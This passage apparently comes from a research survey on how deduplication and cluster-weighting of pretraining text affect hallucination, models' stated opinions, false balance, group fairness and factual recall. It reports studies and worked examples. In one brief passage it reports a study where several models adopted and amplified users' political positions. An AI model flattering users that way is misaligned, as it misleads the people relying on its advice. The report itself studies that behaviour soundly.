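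The proof uses the Good–Turing estimate, which takes the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the factual statements in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the factual statements in further text from the same source would be absent from the training text. A calibrated model must assign roughly that much probability to unseen statements. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

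In words, the hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts seen exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration. In symbols,

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here g(H) is the probability that the model generates a hallucination, and MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by the number of documents, n. Mis(g, p) measures how far the model's probabilities, g, are from the frequencies, p, in the source of the training text, after averaging p over statements to which the model gives similar probabilities. The number s is large when false statements greatly outnumber facts. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Its last two terms are usually small. For a million documents and δ = 0.05, the final one is about half a percentage point.

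The bound assumes independent documents with no errors and at most one fact each. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They also show that a calibrated model can come close to the bound. But they stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated to ordinary text.

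More training data won't necessarily remove the problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that the frequencies of things in text have a long tail, so a larger corpus keeps adding rare items that appear only once. Deduplication can raise the share of such items further, and Kalai and Vempala mention it as one reason that facts may appear just once even in a web-sized corpus.

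Suppose a corpus has 1,000 facts that appear once and 1,000 that appear nine times each. Facts seen once then make up 10% of its 10,000 documents. If the developer keeps one document per fact, that share rises to 100%. The remaining documents are no longer independent draws from the original text, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly, and the 100% share doesn't mean that the model will always hallucinate. A cap of 1,000 documents per fact would change nothing, since no fact appears more than nine times.

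### Repeating some facts on purpose

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, deliberately miscalibrating it might make it hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns (2025; final version February 2026) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by repeating some training examples.

Miao and Kearns began with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the item before it, trained on film facts such as actor, title, director and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then gave extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 training examples, about 6%, which increased miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Giving every example the same extra weight had no effect, because only relative frequencies matter.

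Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four language models on invented biographies. In the main experiment, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. After two thirds of the training, they began repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate of T5-Small, the smallest model, fell by about 40% as its miscalibration rose. But when asked for a particular fact, such as someone's birthday, the model stayed about as accurate as before, whereas without the repetition its accuracy kept improving slowly. Hallucination fell significantly in six of the eight configurations they tested.

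The best time to repeat examples depended on the type of model. Late repetition helped the two T5 models but made the two GPT-2 models hallucinate more. The GPT-2 models improved only with early repetition, by 8% to 10%. Repeating examples both early and late helped none of the four. Most large language models share GPT-2's basic design, so its smaller gains are probably the better guide for them.

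These results give reason to doubt that removing every repeat is always best, since uniform deduplication would have removed the repeats that helped here. They also give reason not to treat better calibration as an improvement in itself, because the models made fewer false statements while matching the frequencies in their source text less closely.

The miscalibration from a cap may not help as well. Adding miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate set by the bound, but not necessarily the actual rate. Miao and Kearns attribute their gains to a shift of probability towards facts that the model already knew well, whereas a cap shifts probability from the most repeated claims towards rarer ones. However, Miao and Kearns suspect, but haven't tested, that repeating the facts seen only once would work better than repeating a random selection. If they are right, that would favour rules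 that give rare text more weight.

The experiments also don't test narrative clusters. Every biography was true by construction, and each question had one right answer. The theory concerns facts that appear once, whereas a cap affects claims that appear thousands of times. A view about libraries has no right answer for a model to become more confident in, and a seeder's pages violate the assumption that the training text contains no errors. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may too readily bring up whatever its developer repeats, and they advise developers to check which examples get the extra weight. If the repeated 5% included the mining company's pages, the model would probably become more confident that the river was clean.

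## Representing the majority opinion

A user can ask a language model whether public libraries should stay free, or how many people think they should. The model can answer the first question well without siding with the majority, but the second has a right answer, which a survey can supply. Cutting ten thousand similar letters about libraries from the training data down to a few hundred could change either answer, possibly by different amounts.

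### Voicing a view and reporting its support

A model's *behaviour distribution* shows how likely the model itself is to give each answer to an opinion question. Its *knowledge distribution* is the set of shares it outputs when asked how many people would give each answer. Researchers usually measure the first from the next-token probabilities of the answer letters (A, B, C) and the second by prompting the model to write percentages.

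They often compare these distributions with a survey using the total variation distance. For two sets of shares p and q over the same answers, this is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

It is the share of probability that would have to move to a different answer for the two sets to match. The survey and model in the table are invented.

| Answer | Survey | Behaviour | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep libraries free | 70% | 95% | 60% |
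| Charge a small fee | 20% | 4% | 25% |
| Don't know | 10% | 1% | 15% |

The behaviour distribution is ½(25 + 16 + 9) = 25 percentage points from the survey, and the knowledge distribution is ½(10 + 5 + 5) = 10 points from it. Both rank free libraries first, so a test of only the top answer would show no difference.

Opinion surveys became a common test for models after Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models and compared the probabilities the models gave each answer letter with the US public's answers. Models further trained on human feedback generally matched the public less well than base models did, and one gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Later training can therefore push almost all the probability onto one answer, whatever the balance of views in the pretraining text.

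In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found that models describe a distribution more accurately than they simulate it. When the researchers told a model how often a biased coin came up heads and asked it to simulate a flip, its probabilities for heads and tails were far from the figures in the prompt, but its written percentages were much closer. On survey questions, GPT-4's average distance from the human answers was 0.229 for written percentages and 0.550 for answer-letter probabilities. The letter probabilities were less accurate than giving every answer an equal share, which would have scored 0.363.

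### How often the two disagree

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured how often the two distributions differ in their top answer. They used the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, and three open models: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Each prompt began with five examples to show the format. In one version, they told the model to answer with a single letter as a typical respondent from a given country, and recorded the probability of each letter. In the other, they asked the model what percentage of that country's respondents would choose each option.

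The top answers differed on 37% of the questions, averaged over the three models. Both prompts asked about the same country, so the differences aren't explained by the fact that a person can, without contradiction, hold one view and report that most people hold another.

The two methods were about equally good at picking a country's most popular answer, or one close to it on the answer scale. The written percentages matched the surveys better because their spread was closer to that of the human answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu measured spread from 0 (one answer has all the weight) to 1 (every answer has the same weight). With no country named in the prompt, the written percentages scored between 0.83 and 0.87 and the letter probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51, while the human answers averaged 0.77. The written percentages therefore tended to be too even, and the letter probabilities too one-sided.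 If a cap on large clusters made a model's output more even, it could worsen the first error and reduce the second, but nobody appears to have tested this.

The researchers also propose a weighted average of the letter probabilities and the written percentages, with the weight chosen mainly to keep the top answer of the letter probabilities. They tested it on six models, adding GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and on three other sets of opinion questions. Its top answer matched the model's own 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the written percentages alone, but the distance from the human answers rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. Most of the gain in agreement comes from how they chose the weight. The method changes only how researchers score a model and doesn't affect its replies to users.

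Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found a similar gap in US politics. They took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 adults and sorted the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. They asked GPT-4o mini to estimate what percentage of each group gave each answer, and separately had it pose as a member of the group twenty times. The direct estimates were closer to the survey results in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The simulated members often all gave the same answer, so a group with a sizeable minority looked unanimous.

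The stated percentages were off by an average of about 9% of the length of the answer scale, with larger errors for conservative groups. An ordinary model can therefore already estimate roughly how common many political views are, and a developer would need to compare the accuracy of a model trained with a cap against that of an ordinary model.

### Why evenly divided countries look well matched

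The percentages OLMo wrote matched answers from Mongolia better than those from any other country except the United States, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. The prompts named no country, so the model gave one set of percentages per question, which Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared with the answers from all 66 countries and regions. Their alignment score is 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of options and W is the average number of steps along the answer scale that the probability would have to move to match a country's answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Unlike total variation, this score penalizes confusing "very important" with "rather important" less than confusing "very important" with "not at all important".

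Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly over the options, so giving every option the same percentage would also match them well, even though it uses no information about any country.

| Country | OLMo's score | Score for equal percentages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

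The averaging method moved Mongolia from second place to tenth. As a check, the researchers tested the models on everyday cultural knowledge of 11 countries. In 10 of 12 comparisons, a country's alignment score tracked the models' accuracy on that country better after the averaging than before.

The same problem could hide the harm done by a tight cap, which pushes views towards equal shares. If a cap made OLMo's percentages completely even, its score would fall by 0.092 for the United States but by only 0.025 for Mongolia. A developer who tested the model on evenly divided populations would miss most of the loss, which would be much easier to see on questions with large majorities.

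An earlier study by the same researchers, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), also found surprisingly high scores for Mongolia and Slovakia. It suggested that models might have picked up indirect signals about these countries from regional media. The evenness of the answers is a simpler explanation, at least for Mongolia.

The 2025 study compared the percentages that eight models wrote with the actual answers to 144 questions from the World Values Survey. The models were most accurate for countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and among the least accurate for Myanmar and Egypt. Scarce training text is one possible reason, but the table suggests that how each country's answers are distributed also matters. OLMo scored 0.125 lower for Myanmar than for the United States, and simply assigning equal percentages to every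 answer option produces a gap of 0.050.

Asking in a country's own language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. This suggests that models learn different mixes of opinion from text in different languages. A cap on documents per view could preserve or erase those differences, depending on whether it applies across languages or within each one. Suppose view A has 9,000 documents in English and 1,000 in Chinese, and view B has the reverse. If the developer pools the two languages and samples 1,000 documents for each view, A keeps its 9 to 1 lead in English and B keeps its lead in Chinese. If the developer instead allows 1,000 documents per view in each language, the views end up evenly split in both languages.

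### Do models' opinions follow the proportions in their text?

A weighting rule can change the views a model expresses only if those views depend on the balance of its training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues compared models' views with the balance of training text on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six training datasets and used a language model to label each political document's position. If s documents support a policy and o oppose it, the dataset's stance on that policy is (s − o)/(s + o), which runs from −1 to 1.

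The study measured the models' stances on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. It put each statement to the models in 72 versions, with 30 answers to each. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88 over seven pairings. It ranged from 0.66 (not statistically significant) for Pythia to 0.96 for a version of Olmo 3 and the data used to fine-tune it.

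Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, also compared models' views with the public's. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on topics such as abortion and voting rights, each with survey answers from at least 1,500 people. They asked eight models 30 times for their view of each ruling and estimated the support for each ruling in five text collections. The views of two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with those in Dolma, the collection they trained on, which were significantly stronger than their correlations with the survey respondents' views.

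Most of the other models showed no significant agreement with the respondents either. Llama-3-70B was an exception, with a correlation of 0.53 with a collection resembling its training data and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, though the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

These results weaken the objection that a cap on large clusters would stop models from accurately representing majority opinion. If the views that models express follow their training text and not the public, those views weren't an accurate representation before the cap either. But the results also suggest that changing the balance of the text would change the views, which strengthens the objection that a developer who sets a cap is making a political choice, even without meaning to.

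Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associative rather than causal. Each of their correlations is based on eight issues. The stances in the pretraining datasets were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably correlate well with a dataset it wasn't trained on. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, also agreed more with three of the public collections than with the respondents. Both teams used language models to label the documents, so any bias shared by the labelling model and the tested models would raise the correlations.

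A high correlation between a model's stances and those in its training text also doesn't show that the model reproduces the text's proportions. Suppose the stances on six issues in the raw text, measured as the share of documents in favor minus the share against, are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.8. Weighting each side by the square root of its document count shrinks them to about 0.5, 0.33, 0.1, −0.1, −0.33 and −0.5. The correlation between the two lists is 0.998, even though every majority is smaller in the second list, where a 90% majority, for example, has become 75%.

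Experiments that change the training text give better evidence of cause. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites one in which Waight and colleagues continued a model's pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state and found that it became more favourable to the Chinese government. But adding this media increased both the number of such documents and their share of the training text, so the experiment doesn't show which matters.

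Some earlier evidence comes from Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They trained copies of BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, each on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. Each copy then completed sentences such as one calling business closures "necessary" or "unnecessary". The copies' scores for each answer correlated at 0.458 with the share of the outlet's audience who gave that answer in surveys, compared with 0.274 for BERT without the news.

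A small number of journalists wrote the news articles in that study, yet the articles helped predict the answers of a much larger audience. Text can therefore carry information about what many people think even if those people wrote none of it. A cap that kept a sample of each outlet's articles might preserve much of this information, as long as the model could still tell which audience each article was for.

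A weighting rule such as a cap might also change a model in ways that a developer could miss by looking only at its advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 contested questions. On public policy, three models adopted and amplified the user's position, one argued against it, and two gave no verdict. Even for a model that followed the user's politics almost perfectly, a simple classifier applied to its internal activity could identify the side the model itself took with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

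### Whether published polls can replace the lost counts

If models learn how common views are mainly from published polls, thinning out the library letters would do little harm to the knowledge distribution. Nobody appears to have tested this by training otherwise identical models with and without poll reports.

Models can use survey figures when someone supplies them, though not always well. Worldwide, 69% of people would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people think that only 43% would. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to estimate this perceived share for each of 125 countries.

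Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points and Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1. When the prompt also gave the share of people who were actually willing, both errors fell to about 5.4 points. Adding that share raised GPT-4o mini's error from 9.0 to 13.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 13.0 to 14.9, because these two models gave it too much weight.

Swapping the country names in the full prompts made almost no difference, so the models were relying mostly on the figures in the prompt rather than on memorised values for each country. This is encouraging for a system that looks up polls when it answers, but it is weaker evidence of whether a model remembers a poll from training. The errors were also larger for poorer and less connected countries, which probably have fewer published surveys.

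Language models made large errors in estimating public opinion during the 2024 US presidential election, despite abundant polling. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared models' daily predictions of the candidates' favourability with five polls. All nine model versions overstated Kamala Harris's favourability. Their median estimate was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls, and the estimates from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were above 80%.

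Most of these models had finished training before Harris became the candidate, so they couldn't have learned the relevant polls. But versions with web search weren't consistently more accurate, which suggests that access to polls isn't enough if a model doesn't find them or gives them too little weight. The prompts also asked the models to predict the exit poll, which is slightly different from reporting current polls.

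Gong and colleagues' more accurate results may be partly due to published polls. Their survey came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o mini's training data runs to October 2023, so the model may have seen summaries of the results. They think the data is unlikely to have included figures for their 20 groups. If the model did learn from such summaries, that would support the idea that polls can replace repetition as a source of information about how common views are, at least on much-studied questions.

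Developers can also teach a model directly how common views are by training it on survey results, as in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025). This would help most on national questions that pollsters ask often. Few people would pay for a survey on a local issue such as a polluted river, so the number of documents expressing each view may be the only evidence of how common it is.

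Polls would also give a seeder an easy way around a cap. The mining company could commission a survey with leading questions and publish one report saying that 80% of residents trust the mine. A cap wouldn't reduce the weight of a single document, and the more a model relies on polls, the more that report would influence it.

### A fringe view as half of a debate

The clearest risk of a tight cap is false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible although the evidence or a clear consensus favours one side. Suppose 99,000 documents accept a scientific finding and 1,000 reject it, and each side forms one cluster. A cap of 1,000 documents per cluster raises the dissenting share from 1% to 50%. Square-root weighting raises it to 9%, and the logarithmic rule raises it to 38%.

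The definition separates matters of fact from matters of opinion, where no answer is objectively correct. Giving both sides equal space can be reasonable on whether libraries should charge a fee, because a reader may want the best arguments for each, but it is misleading on whether vaccines cause autism. Even on the library question, a model that gives both sides equal space shouldn't tell users that the public is evenly split.

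*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that science communication researchers have long warned that false balance makes people underestimate scientific consensus. It tested whether models shift to false balance when a user sounds sceptical about science, and found that this wasn't their main failure. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary models, but the tests changed the user's attitude, not the training text.

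Defenders of a cap can reply that raw counts are also biased, towards whoever publishes most. In the earlier example, where 20% of a population wrote 71% of the text, a tight cap lowers that group's share of the text to 50%, which is still far too high but closer to its 20% share of the population.

Censorship can produce the same imbalance on a national scale. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, argues that Russian-language web text on some topics overrepresents the state's position because the law suppresses the alternatives. The model's developers filtered out some web domains in response. Capping the number of similar documents would have helped less, because a cap can't restore pages that nobody dared to publish. If 100,000 documents repeat the official position and ten dispute it, a cap of 1,000 raises the dissenting share only from 0.01% to 1%.

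Models can also mistake public conformity for agreement while they are in use. In an experiment in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of a group of AI agents privately opposed a policy, but the agents mostly conformed in discussion. Afterwards, dissenting agents estimated what share of the group opposed the policy. Their average estimate was 66% for agents using GPT-4o mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. Accurate counts of what the agents had said would not have corrected these estimates, because the dissenters had kept quiet.

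The case for a cap is strongest for groups that write little. Santurkar and colleagues list widowed people, Mormons and people aged 65 or over among the groups whose views all nine models represented poorly. If such a group holds a distinctive view and the text expressing it forms its own cluster, shrinking the larger clusters gives that view a greater share of the training text. A model might then present the view more accurately when a user asks for the arguments on each side.

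Down-weighting large clusters also gives more relative weight to a small conspiracy movement, because a cluster's size doesn't show whether its members are neglected or wrong. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal balance between political views for a related reason, since equal room for every opinion could include defenses of Nazism. They instead ask developers to document the composition of their data.

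The false-balance objection seems decisive against a tight cap when the question is factual and has a strong consensus. It is weaker for questions of value, provided the model can learn from another source how many people are on each side. A developer could apply different rules to the two kinds of question, but would need software that can reliably distinguish them.

### Which members of a cluster to keep

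A cap also requires a choice of which documents to keep, and that choice can change how groups of people appear even if each view's total weight stays the same. The best available evidence comes from images. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) used SemDeDup to remove half of a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, then trained one model on the full collection and another on the remaining half. The two models' accuracy on six standard benchmarks differed by less than half a percentage point.

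The models differed more in how they treated different groups. On pictures of people in 52 roles, mostly occupations, the average gap in recognition between people who looked masculine and those who looked feminine grew from 10.4 to 11.3 percentage points after deduplication. The largest gap for any role grew from 30.3 to 34.6 points. Results for skin tone were mixed, and the gaps between age groups shrank slightly.

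*FairDeDup* changes only which duplicate is kept. It compares the pictures with text descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. For each set of duplicates, it finds the description that the pictures kept so far match least, then keeps the duplicate that best matches that description. With the same share of pictures removed, the average gender gap was 10.9 points and the worst was 29.8, slightly better than with the full collection. But the method did worse than SemDeDup on the average gap between middle-aged and younger people.

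Slyman and colleagues also applied both methods to a smaller set of labelled pictures and counted the people who remained. The share not labelled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% under SemDeDup and to 32.3% under FairDeDup. The changes were small but consistent across ten runs, and SemDeDup used no information about gender.

Keeping the library letters furthest from the centre of their cluster, as SemDeDup would, favours unusual arguments and could make supporters of free libraries look more eccentric than they are. Random sampling would roughly preserve the mix of writers, though with only a hundred letters left, a group that wrote 1% of the original letters would have about a 37% chance of disappearing. A developer could guarantee such a group a few places, but only if the software puts its letters in the same cluster as the rest. *FairDeDup* has the same limitation. It handles each cluster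 separately, so if the software splits pictures of dancers into one cluster of men and one of women, the method can't balance the two.

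## Factual recall when repeated text is thinned

Some of the largest narrative clusters on the web state facts. Suppose 200,000 pages state that smoking causes lung cancer and 2,000 deny it. If each cluster is capped at 1,000 pages, both sides keep 1,000. The model still has plenty of text to learn the link from, but no longer sees that almost everyone who writes about the question accepts it.

A model can therefore lose a fact, or keep the fact but lose the knowledge that it is widely accepted. Tests of factual recall mostly detect the first loss, because they usually score only whether the answer is right. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer falls from 99% to 60%, its score may not change.

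### How recall grows with exposure

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well OLMo-7B, an open model, recalled 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They tested copies of the model saved during its training on Dolma, up to about 1.7 trillion tokens. To estimate how often a fact appeared in the training text, they counted the documents that contain both its subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris".

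At the last stage, the probability of recall rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that count (correlation 0.93). The link was weak after 41 billion tokens but strong after 125 billion. In English, the model recalled about 80% of the facts after 209 billion tokens and hardly improved after that.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that going from 10 documents about a fact to 100 improves recall about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes a hundred times as many extra documents. Each early document therefore improves recall more than a later one does.

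Liu and colleagues also looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed, and found 108 for English, 502 for Chinese and 3,485 for Arabic. The model still recalled some facts below these cut-offs, including 209 in Arabic. In English, the cut-off classified 82% of the facts correctly, but predicting that the model would recall every fact would have been right for about 80%.

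Many of the rare facts that the model recalled in other languages were common in English, and it seems to have transferred them from English. This happened mostly with names and with questions that have few possible answers, such as which continent a country is in. The transfer would matter if a cap applied to all languages together. If a fact appears in 100,000 English documents and 500 Catalan ones, a random sample of 1,000 keeps about five in Catalan. The model might still name the right continent in Catalan, but would be less likely to recall a fact whose wording differs between the two languages.

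This study observed one model and did not change its training text. Frequent facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons, so removing documents could have a larger or smaller effect than the curve suggests.

Recall depends on the variety of the documents as well as their number. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which models could answer questions about a fact only if their pretraining text had stated it in several different sentence patterns. It also describes an experiment with invented facts, in which each exposure slightly raised the model's probability for a fact and the gain faded unless the fact came up again. A thousand different pages spread through training should therefore support recall better than a thousand copies of one page.

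### Facts with exposure to spare

The benefit of extra text also levels off. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of papers to topics with fewer than 50. They checked each reference against public databases and scored its accuracy from 0 to 1. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

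quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in the scores.

An S-curve is steepest in the middle. On average, a topic with ten times as many papers scored about 0.08 higher. If that is the slope at the midpoint, a tenfold cut in text lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.42, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.93. These figures only illustrate the curve's shape, because the number of papers is a rough stand-in for the amount of training text, and a topic with more papers also has more separate facts to learn.

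*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which each model has a frequency cut-off and memorises facts above it but misses those below. The cut-off is lower for larger models. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that larger models also memorise text after fewer repetitions. A given cap should therefore reduce recall less as models grow.

A cap of 1,000 removes text only from claims with more than 1,000 documents, which are mostly on the flat part of the curve. Square-root weighting also thins smaller clusters. It reduces a cluster of 200 documents to a weight of about 14, in a range where the curve is steeper. The developer can make up for this by scaling all the weights back up, but that increases repetition.

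Whether a cap helps a model recall rare facts depends on how the developer fills the space it frees. If the cap removes 19% of the tokens and the developer replaces them by drawing more of everything else, each remaining text counts about 1.23 times as much, which adds less than one point out of 100 on Smith and colleagues' average slope. If the developer instead fills the whole 19% with more copies of documents about rare facts that make up 1% of the corpus, those documents count 20 times as much, which adds about 10 points on the same slope. The second estimate is optimistic, because twenty passes over one document provide less variety than twenty different documents.

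A small model may also have no room for more facts. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that models store fewer facts than they could when the training text contains more information than they can hold, and that uneven frequencies make this worse. The paper's remedy uses the training loss to select data with fewer facts and more even frequencies. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as it did without this selection, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the text. A cap provides only part of this remedy, because it makes frequencies more even but doesn't reduce the number of facts.

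### The harm from heavy repetition

The case for thinning repeated text rests partly on older evidence that repetition damages a model's general ability. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform only about as well as a model half its size.

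Moderate numbers of repeats did the most damage, as in the newer experiments described earlier. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a model is just able to memorise text repeated this often, and uses much of its capacity doing so. The ability to copy text from earlier in a prompt suffered most. With 3% repeats at the worst setting, copying fell to the level of a model a third of the size, while general prediction fell at most to the level of a model 15% smaller.

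The update in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* uses training lengths closer to current practice. The most damaging number of repeats was about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters and about 155 for one with 344 million, so larger models reach the harmful range after fewer repeats. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the harm from repeating data grows faster than the number of repeats, especially for large models with little unique text. But it also treats repeated tokens as useful, because models still learn from them even as they add to overfitting.

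All three concern exact repeats and how well a model predicts text in general. They support removing extra copies of a page, but give little reason to remove accounts of the same event written by many different people.

### Tencent's graded rule

The most direct evidence on recall comes from *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, published in August 2026 by Wang, Wang and colleagues at Tencent. They looked for repeated passages inside documents. They split each document at line breaks and sentence endings, and joined pieces shorter than 32 characters to the text that followed. They replaced numbers with placeholders so that templates differing only in a date or price would match, then counted identical passages across the whole corpus.

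Their rule for how many copies to keep imitates a side effect of older software. Developers often split a corpus into N parts and search each part separately, because searching everything at once costs too much. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues analyse, a copy survives only if it is alone in its part. When C copies fall into the parts at random, the other C − 1 all miss a given copy's part with probability (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). The expected number of survivors is therefore

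C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

Wang and colleagues kept this formula, dropped the splitting, and used N to set how strictly the rule thins repeated text. With their choice of N = 100/3, the formula peaks at about 12 copies for a passage found 33 times and falls to one for a passage found about 170 times. The rule keeps fewer copies of longer passages, and only one of any passage of 512 characters or more. The table shows the rule's results for three lengths.

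| Copies found | Kept at 64 characters | Kept at 256 characters | Kept at 512 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 33 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The final text can contain somewhat more, because the software deletes a stretch of surplus passages only if the stretch is at least 100 characters long.

As with FineWeb2's weights, a very common passage can end up with less weight than a moderately common one. Wang and colleagues justify this by citing samples they read, in which passages with many copies were mostly page templates, licences, advertisements and automatic messages, while those with few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted text.

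They tested the rule on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text with 6.28 trillion tokens. They trained a Hy-MT2-30B-A3B model on each of six versions of the data, using 294.9 billion tokens each time. The model has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. In the table, Natural Questions and TriviaQA both measure factual recall, and the average covers eight tests.

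| Version of the data | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 25.87 | 78.75 | 58.67 | 51.89 |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 27.65 | 77.92 | 57.71 | 51.51 |
| Same, then suffix array | 28.67 | 78.06 | 60.03 | 52.79 |
| Same, then one copy of each passage | 24.32 | 77.36 | 60.23 | 52.14 |
| Same, then graded rule | 28.14 | 78.89 | 59.43 | 52.90 |
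| Graded rule only | 27.01 | 78.06 | 60.78 | 52.92 |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same groups of matching passages. Compared with the graded rule, keeping one copy lowered scores by 3.8 points on Natural Questions and 1.5 on TriviaQA, but raised them by 0.8 on MMLU and 0.9 on a set of school maths problems. We'd expect this if repetition mainly helps a model recall particular facts and does less for exam questions and reasoning.

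Training on only part of the corpus may explain some of the loss. The version with one copy of each passage had 799.55 billion tokens, so a training run of 294.9 billion tokens covered about 37% of it. If the team sampled at random, a passage with a single copy had a 63% chance of never appearing in training. A passage that kept 12 copies under the graded rule was almost certain to appear, and appeared about four times on average. A developer who trained on the entire corpus might therefore find a smaller difference.

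The evidence for the formula itself is weaker. The suffix array, which searched separate parts of the corpus, scored highest on Natural Questions and came within 0.13 points of the best average. The two rows that apply the graded rule differ by more than a point on Natural Questions. The results are fair evidence against keeping only one copy, but they don't show that the peak should be at 33.

Wang and colleagues also tried the rule on 561.53 billion tokens of web pages containing computer code. It removed about a tenth of the text and raised the average score on five tests from 37.98 to 41.40. Four of those tests measure programming, so the result is weak evidence about factual recall.

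The software matched passages by their characters, except for numbers. If ten thousand supporters of free libraries pasted the same slogan into their letters, it would cut the slogan to one copy. If their opponents pasted a 64-character slogan into 33 letters, it would keep 12 copies. It would find no matches among the mining company's paraphrases.

### When copies mark better text

Removing duplicates can also lower the quality of what remains. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found this while building a dataset from 96 snapshots of the web. They first removed near-duplicates across all the snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest, which cut as much as 90% of the oldest ones and left 4 trillion tokens. A 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored little better than one trained on data with no deduplication. Removing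 duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better scores.

To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text the first method had kept and another on the text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The method had started with the newest snapshot, so it kept a page from 2013 only if no later snapshot contained anything similar. Good pages tend to stay online, so their 2013 copies tended to be removed, and what was left included more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text.

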